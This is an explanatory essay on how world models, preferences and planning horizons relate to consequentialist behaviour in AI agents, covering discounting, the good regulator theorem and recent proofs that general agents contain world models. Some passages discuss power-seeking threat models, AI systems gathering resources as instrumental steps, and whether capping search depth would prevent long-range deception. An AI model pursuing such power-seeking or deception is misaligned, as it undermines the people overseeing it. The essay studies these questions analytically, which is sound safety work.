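# Planning horizon and the step from having a world model to consequentialist behaviour

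## The missing premise: predicting the future and acting for its sake

A world model is information within a system that can be used to predict how the system's environment changes, in particular the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Engineers have long used such models to plan the movements of machines, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) suggests that training on internet text may give large language models implicit world models. Consequentialist behaviour means choosing actions because of the outcomes the system expects from them, including outcomes several steps away. The system's planning horizon is, loosely, how far ahead an outcome can be and still affect its choice.

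AI safety researchers care about the step from world models to consequentialist behaviour because many of their scenarios depend on it. They worry about systems that would gather money, computing power or influence as a means to some later outcome, and a system has no such reason to gather them unless that outcome already affects its choices. In his essay series on the risks of artificial general intelligence, *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo uses "consequentialist" for agents whose preferences among actions depend mainly on what those actions bring about. The word has that sense here, rather than its sense in ethics, where it names the view that an act is right or wrong by its consequences alone.

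### The argument and its gap

In its shortest form the argument from prediction to steering has three steps:

1. A system that does well at a wide range of multi-step tasks contains a world model.
2. With a world model, a system can work out what its actions would lead to, many steps ahead.
3. So a capable system will steer the world towards particular outcomes.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of step 1 for simple environments. Step 2 needs little more than repetition, because a model that predicts one step ahead can use each prediction as the starting point for the next, as long as its errors stay small. Step 3 does not follow. For example, a flight simulator predicts how each movement of the controls would affect an aircraft minutes later, but it doesn't try to reach a destination.

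Two further premises, both necessary, would complete the argument from having a world model to consequentialist behaviour. The preference premise is that the system ranks outcomes as better or worse and selects its actions by that ranking. The horizon premise is that the ranking includes outcomes many steps away and gives them enough weight to change what the system does now. A system with preferences only about the next moment will choose its actions only for their effects on that moment, however far ahead it can predict.

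The mathematics shows the same gap. Richens and colleagues describe the environment as a Markov decision process, the standard frame for step-by-step decisions, with two pieces missing: it has no reward function and no discount factor. A reward function would state which outcomes count, and for how much. A discount factor would state how much delay matters. These are more or less the preference premise and the horizon premise, and a world model, being an estimate of what follows what, contains neither. (The agents in their theorem receive goals from outside, one after another.)

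*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a system as planning towards internally represented goals if the system represents outcomes that its behaviour could influence, represents predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A world model could supply the outcomes and the predictions, but something else has to make the system favour some outcomes and choose actions accordingly. The definition also doesn't specify how far in the future the outcomes must be, so a system could fully meet it while planning only for the next second.

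Language models can predict consequences without using those predictions to choose what they write. In the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a language model may write a decent business plan on request. The plan is full of predicted consequences, but the model does not choose its words by predicting and comparing the effects of different texts. This description fits a model trained purely to continue text better than one trained on the results of long tasks, where the question is more open. Carlsmith adds that people, who can plan, often act without planning too.

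His earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), had put most of this into a single property, "agentic planning", which meant making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. The 2025 essay lists the ability to plan, behaviour that planning actually drives, concern for outcomes, and a long enough time horizon as separate conditions for the kind of power-seeking he has in mind, and a system could lack any one of them. Ngo had made a similar separation in 2020. He thinks goal-directedness combines six traits, including planning (considering many sequences of behaviour, long ones included), consequentialism (judging them by their outcomes) and scale (sensitivity to effects over large distances and long times). He treats each as a spectrum. A satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around congestion is consequentialist to a limited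 extent, and a question-answering system could work without planning or consequentialism.

The preference premise also requires a particular kind of preference. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Steven Byrnes retells a stock example of irrationality in which a restaurant customer repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back. This is self-defeating if the customer cares which pizza ends up on the table, but not if the customer enjoys making the waiter run. Byrnes reserves "consequentialist" for preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, ideally long after. He holds that an agent can have some preferences of that kind alongside others, such as a preference that people stay in control throughout. A commenter on his essay objects that a preference about how events unfold is still a preference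 about consequences in the physical world. That is a fair point about the word "consequentialist", but the distinction still matters for behaviour, since someone who wants the waiter to run has no need to arrange anything for next year.

### States, actions, rewards and delay

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has exact terms for these ideas. At each step the environment is in some *state*. In chess, the state is the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. The system takes an *action*, which leads to a new state. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ comes next if the system takes action a in state s. In a Markov decision process, that chance depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

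A *policy* is the rule a system uses to turn its observations into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Zhu treats policies and world models as distinct capabilities with a common form. Both are conditional predictions. A policy predicts the next action given the situation, and a world model predicts what comes next given the action. (Zhu uses "world model" more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics.) One network can make both kinds of prediction, which is partly why people so easily confuse the two.

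A *reward* is a number that scores what has just happened. An *episode* is a bounded stretch of interaction in training, over which the trainer adds up the reward. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the environment returns to a standard starting state when an episode ends, regardless of how the episode went.

*Discounting* settles how much delay costs. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1, and each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by it. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step and so on, the discounted total, or *return*, is

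r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0, only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight, and with γ = 0.99 it keeps about 90 per cent. Practitioners usually choose a value close to 1, according to *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026). They keep it below 1 partly because this makes an endless sum of bounded rewards finite. The discount factor used in training therefore does not necessarily reflect anyone's considered view of how much the future matters.

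A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward expected from a state. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, distinguishes two forms, one for the return from a state under a given policy and one for the return from taking a particular action there and then following the policy. The value of a state is the expected reward for the next action plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the state that follows. The value of the current state therefore includes rewards from far in the future, so a system that has learned a value function can act for distant outcomes without simulating them when it chooses an action.

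### A coin or a key

A small example separates prediction, preference and horizon. An agent can take either a coin or a key, but not both. Taking the coin gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Taking the key gives 0 immediately, 0 at the next step while the agent walks to a locked box, and 3 at the step after that, when the agent opens the box. The agent's world model is completely accurate and stays the same throughout.

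The coin is worth 1 whatever the discount factor. The key is worth 0 + γ × 0 + γ² × 3, which is 3γ². With γ = 0, the key is worth nothing and the agent takes the coin. At γ = 0.5, the key is worth 0.75, so the agent still takes the coin. The agent takes the key when 3γ² exceeds 1, which requires γ to be above 1/√3, or about 0.58. At γ = 0.9, the key is worth 2.43, so the agent takes it.

The agent that takes the coin and the agent that takes the key differ only in their horizon. Both correctly predict that the key leads to the box and that opening the box yields 3. This prediction has no effect on what the agent with γ = 0 does, but it leads the agent with γ = 0.9 to take the key. For that agent, taking the key is an *instrumental action*, which means that it has no value of its own and the agent does it because it helps to obtain something later.

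An agent can get the same answer from a value function without any search. At γ = 0.9, the state in front of the box is worth 3, the state one step earlier with the key in hand is worth 2.7, and taking the key is worth 2.43. An agent that had learned these values would only have to compare 2.43 with 1.

The example also shows that a long horizon has no effect on the agent's choice without suitable preferences. If the box holds 0.5 instead of 3, the agent takes the coin at every discount factor, even γ = 1. More generally, if the box holds a reward R and opens with probability p, the agent takes the key when p × R × γ² exceeds 1. The world model supplies p, the preferences supply R, and γ sets the horizon. With R = 3, if the lock works only half the time and the agent knows it, the threshold for γ rises from 0.58 to about 0.82.

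Seeing an agent take a key does not settle which of these is at work, because an agent with γ = 0 that valued each key itself at more than 1 would do the same. Ngo and colleagues describe something close to this in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded an agent for opening boxes that each needed a key. In training there were more boxes than keys. When the agent was tested with more keys than boxes, it went on skilfully collecting keys, most of which no longer opened anything. To find out whether an agent takes a key for the sake of the box, an experimenter has to remove the box and see whether the agent still takes the key.

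### Five things called "horizon"

The γ in this example is the discount factor the agent itself uses to evaluate its options when it makes a choice. A training procedure also has a discount factor, and the two can differ.

| Horizon | What it measures | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead horizon | How many future steps a system takes into account, explicitly or implicitly, when it chooses an action | Steps | A chess program searches six moves deep |
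| Optimisation horizon | How far back in time training passes credit from a reward to earlier actions | Steps | A win at move 60 makes the opening move more likely in later games |
| Goal horizon | How far into the future the outcomes lie that a system's goals concern | Time in the world | A goal that a company should still be growing in five years |
| Episode length | How long one bounded stretch of training interaction lasts | Steps | A board game stops after 60 moves and the pieces go back |
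| Task horizon | The length of a task a system can complete | A skilled person's working time | A system repairs software faults that would take an engineer two hours, though it needs four minutes |

The literature rarely distinguishes between the five kinds of horizon. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses "horizon", and the letter H, for the number of steps in an episode. Carlsmith's "adequate time horizon" is a goal horizon. When Richens and colleagues write about long-horizon goals, they often mean goals with many sub-goals in sequence, which doesn't exactly match any of the five.

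These quantities can differ within one system. A delivery firm's route planner may compare sequences of two hundred stops but place no value on anything that happens after the van returns this evening, so its lookahead is long even though its goal horizon ends today. Carlsmith gives a similar example in which a system must finish a coding task within ten minutes. Breaking into other computers for more processing power might help in principle, but the system might not have time to do that and then use the extra power. In those ten minutes it could still do work that would take a human engineer a day, so a system can have a long task horizon and a very short goal horizon.

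The time horizon of an agent's goals can also differ from the horizon over which it was trained. Training with a discount factor of γ = 0 passes no credit back from later rewards to earlier actions, even within an episode of a thousand steps. Goals can also reach further than training did. Ngo observes that evolution never selected to any significant degree for humans who cared about events several centuries away, yet some people now hope to make a difference over millennia. He also warns against inferring goals from results. Humanity's spread over the planet did not require anyone to plan across centuries, only many people who each made a slightly better tool or explored slightly further than before.

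The horizon premise directly concerns lookahead horizon and goal horizon. The system has to take distant outcomes into account (lookahead horizon), and those outcomes have to matter to it (goal horizon). The coin-and-key agent with γ = 0 could be failing either requirement, and its choice alone would not show which. Optimisation horizon and episode length are facts about training that might cause the premise to hold or fail. Task horizon measures performance, and people try to infer the other four from it.

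### From long tasks to long goals

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes one of the boldest versions of that inference. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he claims that AI systems' poor performance on long tasks at the time and their lack of anything like desire were "more-or-less the same fact". He argues that the world is large and full of surprises, so a plan with a distant target has to get past obstacles nobody foresaw, and the way to do that is to keep turning back towards the target. He calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves wants checkmate in this sense.

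The argument infers steering directly from performance, without relying on world models. If it is sound, a system that can complete long-horizon tasks also satisfies some form of both missing premises. But wanting something in the behaviourist sense implies little about how far ahead a system's goals extend. A chess program steers persistently towards mate and then stops, and its success is no evidence of a concern with next week. A language model that works around obstacles to reach whatever target its user names may work just as well towards a different target tomorrow, so it is hard to attribute a lasting goal of its own to it. Soares himself allows that a system may pursue a different target from the one in its training. That leaves the goal horizon open as well, and the horizon need not be longer than the one in training. Byrnes, reviewing the essay later, added that a system could want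 a distant outcome and also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to choose integrity when the two conflict.

None of this makes the missing premises unlikely. Ngo doubts that goal-directedness simply emerges from intelligence, and expects that training would have to select for it. But he also expects training in complex environments to do this, because he thinks agents that plan over long periods will do better there. Byrnes sees very good reasons to expect powerful future systems to act on preferences about the distant future. Carlsmith thinks that existing agents meet many of his conditions, since companies are trying to build systems that can carry out a week's project or run a firm. He finds the time horizon condition harder to judge. He knows of no strong commercial argument for systems that optimise over unbounded time, and many useful tasks are over quickly, but there will be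 demand for long-term work such as managing a retirement portfolio.

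## What the theorems on agents and world models prove

The argument from prediction to steering starts with the claim that a capable system contains a world model. In the 1970s, mathematicians and engineers first asked whether a device that controls something well must contain a model of it, and they concluded, with qualifications, that it must. Recent theorems support the claim more firmly for agents that can achieve many different goals. But all of these results go from good performance to a model, and the argument also needs a step from having a model to behaviour.

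### The heater and the hidden model

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the *internal model principle* in 1976. It concerns controllers, devices that hold a quantity at a target despite outside disturbances. The two showed that to bring the error to zero, and keep doing so even if the properties of the machine it controls change slightly, a controller must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

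For example, suppose a room loses heat at a constant rate and would settle 8 degrees below the target without heating. Every few minutes, a controller measures the error and adds half of it to the heater's setting. Each unit of the setting warms the room by one degree. The error falls from 8 to 4, then 2, 1, 0.5 and so on towards zero, while the setting rises to 8, which exactly offsets the heat loss, and stays there.

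A cruder controller, which makes the heat proportional to the current error, can't do this, because the heat would go off if the error reached zero. If it supplies 3 units of heat for each degree of error, the room settles 2 degrees too cold, where the heater supplies 6 units instead of the 8 needed to hold the target temperature.

The controller that accumulates past error contains a model of the constant disturbance in the sense that, when the error is zero, its accumulated total follows the same rule as the disturbance, "the next value equals the present value". To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls like a wave, the controller would need a part that oscillates at the same frequency. But the heater's controller only adds up past errors. It makes no forecasts, such as what the temperature will be in an hour, and never compares what two settings would lead to.

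### The good regulator theorem

A more famous paper with a much bolder title, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), considers a regulator that responds to the state of a system. The state and the response together determine the outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's flight is part of the system, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They drew the broad conclusion from their theorem that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator.

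Conant and Ashby's proof depends on their definition of an optimal regulator as one that makes the *entropy* of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a particular state and sometimes another, and these lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by giving the response with the more common outcome more often, so it is not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and removing all but one of them would not raise the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator thus has exactly one response for each state of the system, a rule that Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

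The good regulator theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense. In what has become the standard criticism, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) points out that the proof only makes the regulator equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then responds to it. The regulator itself need not reconstruct anything. Richens and colleagues add that a regulator could count as a model of its surroundings even if it responded to every state in the same way.

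A low-entropy outcome can still be a failure in the ordinary sense. If a greenhouse heater is always off, the outcome on winter nights is very predictable, but the plants freeze. Conant and Ashby also concede that some regulators may be just as successful without being models, though they describe these regulators as unnecessarily complex.

There are also practical counterexamples. In *A “good regulator theorem” for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside them. The paper proposes a different theorem, that an observer can interpret an agent as having a model if the agent succeeds at a regulation task. This theorem covers more cases, but it does so by treating the model as part of the observer's description of the agent.

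johnswentworth's proposed repair adds a second input, which arrives later and determines which of many tasks the system faces. A system that has to store information before it knows its task must keep whatever any of those tasks might require. If the tasks are varied enough, it must keep a great deal of information about its surroundings. A single task, like keeping a room warm, doesn't require this.

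### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

The theorem by Richens and colleagues also relies on a variety of tasks. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always knows which state it is in. It is *goal-conditioned*, meaning that it takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. In the basic version it is also deterministic, so the same goal and history always produce the same action.

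The goals consist of simple conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require several conditions in sequence, or allow alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to deal with a broken machine, either by carrying out a fixed series of repairs, each with the right result, or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm.

Two numbers describe how good the agent is. The *goal depth* n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence. The *failure rate* δ (delta) limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any agent could reach. If the best possible agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time.

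The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Imagine a robot and a stiff door that opens with probability P whenever the robot pushes it. An experimenter who wants to discover P gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- raise the left arm, then push the door on ten occasions and have it open at most k times;
- raise the right arm, then push the door on ten occasions and have it open more than k times.

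Raising an arm doesn't affect the door, but it commits the robot to one of the alternatives, so a competent robot will raise the arm that goes with the more probable one. If P is 0.3, the chances are as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Arm a perfect robot raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
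| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The experimenter raises k from zero and notes when the robot changes arms. A perfect robot changes at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten attempts gives 0.3, which happens to be exactly right. An imperfect robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse alternative as long as that alternative has at least half the chance of the better one, so it might change arms at k = 2, 3 or 4. The experimenter then learns only that P is roughly between 0.2 and 0.4.

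More attempts give a more precise estimate, because the proportion of openings tends to be closer to P over a long run, but they also require a deeper goal. Each attempt adds two sub-goals (to reach the door and push it, then to get the required result), and raising the arm adds one more overall, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. By repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state, the experimenter can recover all the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

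Theorem 1 puts a limit on the error. For a transition with true probability P, the estimate differs from P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, a perfect agent with a goal depth of 51 gives an error of at most 0.10. If the failure rate rises to 0.5, the limit rises only to 0.14. Greater depth can make up for a much higher failure rate. An agent that reaches a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) on every goal up to depth 501 also gives an error of at most 0.10. At a goal depth of n = 1, the formula divides by zero, so the theorem sets no limit.

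The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, a perfect agent at depth 51 could still give an estimate that is wrong by about 0.006, six times the true probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited goal depth, may not need to learn some rare transitions at all. A long-horizon agent could therefore know well how its surroundings ordinarily work and still be quite wrong about unusual accidents.

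They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then applied a simplified version of the procedure to them, with goals of depth 10 to 600. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as n to the power −1/2, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4 per cent, so the error roughly halved when n quadrupled.

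All of these agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's worst-case assumption. The method still worked because good average performance was enough. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. The improvement probably levels off because more queries cannot correct mistakes in what the agent has learned.

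The agents in the experiment, however, had an explicit world model and planned with it, so the results show only that the method can recover a model that is known to be there. The claim that agents trained without an explicit model also develop one rests on the proof, because the experiment provides no independent evidence for it.

### What short-sighted agents reveal

Theorem 1 sets no limit at n = 1, which leaves open whether an agent that acts only for immediate results needs a world model. Theorem 2 covers this case by considering myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices are consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for any individual transition probability.

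A perfect myopic agent needs only a list that gives, for each starting state and each set of target states, the action most likely to lead to the target. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have identical effects. Every action is then equally good for every target, so any list is perfect. The probabilities in this environment can take any value as long as they are the same for all actions, so nobody could work them out from the list.

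This rules out numerical limits on individual probabilities, but not comparisons between actions. Suppose a perfect myopic agent whose goal is to ring a bell has two levers that might ring it, and pulls the left one. An observer can infer that the left lever is at least as likely as the right one to ring the bell. The probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01, or equal, but they can't be 0.1 and 0.9. The agent's choice therefore excludes half of the possible pairs of probabilities, though each probability on its own could still have any value.

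A perfect myopic agent must therefore contain some information about what its actions cause, because it needs to rank them by how likely they are to produce each immediate result. Richens and colleagues conclude that world models become necessary only for agents with several sub-goals over several steps, which is correct if a world model has to include approximate probabilities. The theorem is compatible with a myopic agent having a world model. The agent that takes the coin in the earlier example has a perfect one, although it cares only about its immediate reward.

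Some agents fit neither theorem. The goal "reach the far corner eventually" has a depth of 1 but could take thousands of steps. An agent could achieve it without any world model by moving at random, because these goals have no deadline and random movement eventually reaches every state in this kind of environment. Goal depth is therefore a poor measure of how long a goal takes. The theorem relies on long sequences of sub-goals, which make small differences in probability matter. The number of steps between sub-goals doesn't affect the result.

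### Chance, hidden states and uneven knowledge

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see the whole state of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but an experimenter could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Below that threshold, an experimenter can look at which arm the robot raises more often. The guarantee is looser than in the original theorem. For P = 0.5 and a goal depth of 51, the largest possible error for an agent with a failure rate of zero is about 0.18 rather than 0.10.

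The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof don't require the agent to find its way around. It only needs to pick the better of the two bets, and after its first action it can move at random, since it will eventually come to the door often enough. The person who sets the goals states them in terms of the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without ever being able to tell.

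The result depends on these choices. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying probabilities. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if delay were penalized, because random movement would then no longer be the best way to reach the door. This is a significant gap for any argument about planning horizons, where the penalty for delay is one of the main quantities.

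Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be much less general. The original proof uses goals with very many alternatives, since three openings in ten attempts can happen in 120 orders. His version needs only goals with two alternatives, such as "the door opens once" or "the door stays shut s times in a row". If P = 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (probability 0.24). These two choices place P between about 0.28 and 0.32. In general, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

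Another weakness is the requirement that the agent be competent at every goal up to a given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent is deterministic and its choices depend only on the goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which the agent does worse. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which fixes a depth first. But it means that asking an imperfect agent about deeper and deeper goals may not yield an arbitrarily accurate world model, because the failure rate may climb towards 1 as the goals get deeper.

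Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. They construct goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and check whether the agent's choices on them are accurate enough. If they are, the researchers certify the transition, and the error in its estimated probability is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

for failure rates below one half. At a goal depth of 100, in one of their comparisons, this limits the error to 0.67 per cent, while the bound from Richens and colleagues allows 5.31 per cent. The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, however, so the advantage is greatest for agents that rarely fail. The check also requires the experimenter to know the true probability already, or to have a good estimate of it. This makes the procedure useful for auditing an agent in a simulator and much less useful in an unfamiliar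 environment.

They also ran a test in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at places where the agent's knowledge had passed the check, the agent consistently fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and some paper at places that had failed the check, the same agent moved erratically and often got stuck going round in loops. This agent too planned with an explicit model, so the test shows how uneven knowledge limits planning and leaves open whether other kinds of agents plan. (Small errors in a model also limit how far ahead it is useful to plan.)

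These results suggest that agents have accurate knowledge of the parts of the world their successes depend on, but may have very poor knowledge of the rest. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent fails at a set of goals, an observer can invent a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would have been competent. This makes it easy to misjudge an agent that does badly, because its behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether its model or its planning is wrong.

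### Why the inference does not run backwards

Richens and colleagues relate their theorem to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a world model and a policy. Their theorem covers the remaining case, deriving the world model from a policy and the goals it pursues.

A world model alone determines neither a goal nor a policy. Richens and colleagues point out that one could in principle use an accurate model to calculate a good policy for any well-defined objective, but the objective has to come from elsewhere. They also observe that an agent could learn a world model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly. Competence at long-horizon goals implies a world model, but nobody has proved that having a world model implies such competence.

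This matters for the argument from prediction to steering because the theorem assumes much of what that argument is meant to establish. The robot in the proof raises its left or right arm depending on how often a door will open over the next ten attempts, so its first action already depends on outcomes far in the future. It would therefore be circular to use the theorem to infer a world model from capable behaviour, and then use the world model to explain why the system acts for distant outcomes. The theorem gives no reason to expect such dependence on later outcomes in a system whose behaviour doesn't already show it.

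Representation theorems, an older family of results, do produce preferences. Leonard Savage's version, from the 1950s, shows that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, given some set of beliefs. But Richens and colleagues object that present AI systems mostly don't satisfy these rules, and that the beliefs the theorem assigns need not correspond to anything the agent has learned about the real world. It may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts completely at random. They add that these theorems typically deal with one-step choices, and so offer little help with the horizon premise.

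Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they have shown that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. For example, a lookup table could list the right arm to raise for each of the experimenter's goals. Anyone who read the table could work out how often the door opens, so the table contains a model of the door in the theorem's sense, but nothing in it simulates a door or looks ahead.

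This possibility becomes less plausible as the agent becomes more general. The number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, according to Cifuentes, so no physical system could store a separate answer for each of them. A system that handled them all would have to generate its answers, and an obvious way to do that is to consult a compact model of the environment when it chooses. But the same paper shows that each transition's probability can be recovered from a set of goals whose size grows only in proportion to n, and a modest table could store the answers for those. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether an agent plans or has stored the right answers. To find out, researchers have to look inside the agent, as some have done with trained networks.

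Even an agent that plans with its model could satisfy the theorem without having any lasting goals of its own, since the experimenter supplies its goals and each may be the exact opposite of the last. The experimenter also chooses how many sub-goals each task has, which determines how far the agent's concern extends. An agent could be perfect at tasks with 500 sub-goals and still do nothing when nobody gives it a task.

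## How the length of lookahead changes what an agent does

A world model that predicts only one step ahead can support planning over any number of steps, because a program can feed its predictions back into it. To find the chance of reaching a particular state in two steps, the program multiplies the chance of the first transition by the chance of the second and adds up the results over every possible state in between. The program sets the horizon by how many times it repeats this process, so the same model could be used to plan two steps ahead or two thousand.

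### Searching to a fixed depth

The most direct way to plan with a model is to *search*. The planner considers sequences of actions up to some fixed depth, predicts where each would lead, adds up the discounted rewards, and takes the first action of the best sequence. In the coin-and-key example, the coin gives a reward of 1 at once and the key leads to a reward of 3 two steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a search of depth 1 or 2 finds no reward after the key, so the agent takes the coin. A search of depth 3 reaches the open box and values the key at 2.43. A depth limit therefore excludes all rewards beyond it, whereas discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards.

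Deep searches take a lot of computation. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a thousand three-step sequences and ten billion ten-step sequences, so practical planners sample a small number of promising ones.

Most planners also don't carry out their whole chosen sequence. They take the first action, observe the resulting state, and search again from there. Engineers call this *receding-horizon planning* because the point where the search stops moves one step further ahead each time. It lets a planner with a short search complete long tasks, much as a driver who can see only fifty metres of road can cross a country by following signposts. But it doesn't help when the agent must give something up now for a gain that lies beyond the search. The agent that searches to depth 2 takes the coin, and by the time it searches again the key is no longer available.

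Successful systems can search only a few steps ahead. *HaM-World* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models, reports that the planner TD-MPC2 looks three steps ahead in its official configuration. This is enough because TD-MPC2 also has a value function, which estimates the rewards after the third step.

### Search that ends in a value function

A planner with a value function scores a sequence of d actions by adding the discounted rewards it predicts for those steps to γᵈ times the estimated value of the state where the search stops.

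In the coin-and-key example with γ = 0.9, holding the key is worth 2.7. A search of depth 1 that uses this value scores taking the key at 0 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43, the same score as a search of depth 3 without a value function. The agent takes the key because of a box it will open two steps later, although it has simulated only one step.

An agent with a limited search depth can therefore still have a long horizon. This matters for safety because preventing an AI system from searching more than a dozen steps ahead would rule out a long deception only if its value function were short-sighted as well. If the agent's value function had been trained with γ = 0.5, holding the key would be worth 1.5, the search would score the key at 0.75, and the agent would take the coin.

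Some systems don't search when they act. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system, uses its world model during training to generate imagined sequences of events, which are 15 steps long in the official configuration. It learns a policy and a value function from these sequences, and the policy then picks actions directly. *When to Trust Your Model* likewise uses a learned model to train a policy, rather than for receding-horizon planning. A policy trained this way might still favour actions whose rewards come much later, even without searching.

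Explicit search does make a difference when circumstances change. Suppose someone empties the box and the agent updates its world model. A search of depth 3 predicts an empty box, so the agent takes the coin. A search of depth 1 still relies on the stored value of 2.7, so the agent keeps taking the key until further training lowers that value. Until then, it behaves as if it valued keys for themselves. More generally, a search of depth d multiplies the effect of any error in the value function by γᵈ. With γ = 0.9, 90 per cent of the error remains at depth 1 but only 12 per cent at depth 20. Explicit search is also easier to supervise, at least where people can read the predicted states, because a value function outputs only a number.

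### How far ahead it pays to look

Errors in a world model build up over a long search because each prediction starts from the one before. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its mistakes never cancel out, it will be right about 90 per cent of the time after ten steps and 37 per cent of the time after a hundred. Actual accuracy may be lower, because a mistaken prediction can describe a state unlike anything in the training data, and the model then has to predict the next step from that state.

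A standard bound expresses this in terms of the discount factor. Suppose that the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most ε, that it has the rewards right, and that each reward lies between 0 and Rmax. Its estimate of what a given policy is worth is then wrong by at most

γεRmax / (1 − γ)².

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice for different reasons. Total discounted future reward is at most Rmax × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals Rmax/(1 − γ), so mistaking one next state for another can change the predicted total by at most that amount. The model can make such a mistake at every step, and the discount weights of all the steps also add up to 1/(1 − γ).

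For example, if ε = 0.01 and rewards are at most 1, the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.9 with γ = 0.9, where the largest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, it can be wrong by up to 99, where the largest possible value is 100. A model with errors of 1 per cent therefore has a useful guarantee over roughly ten steps, but practically none over a hundred.

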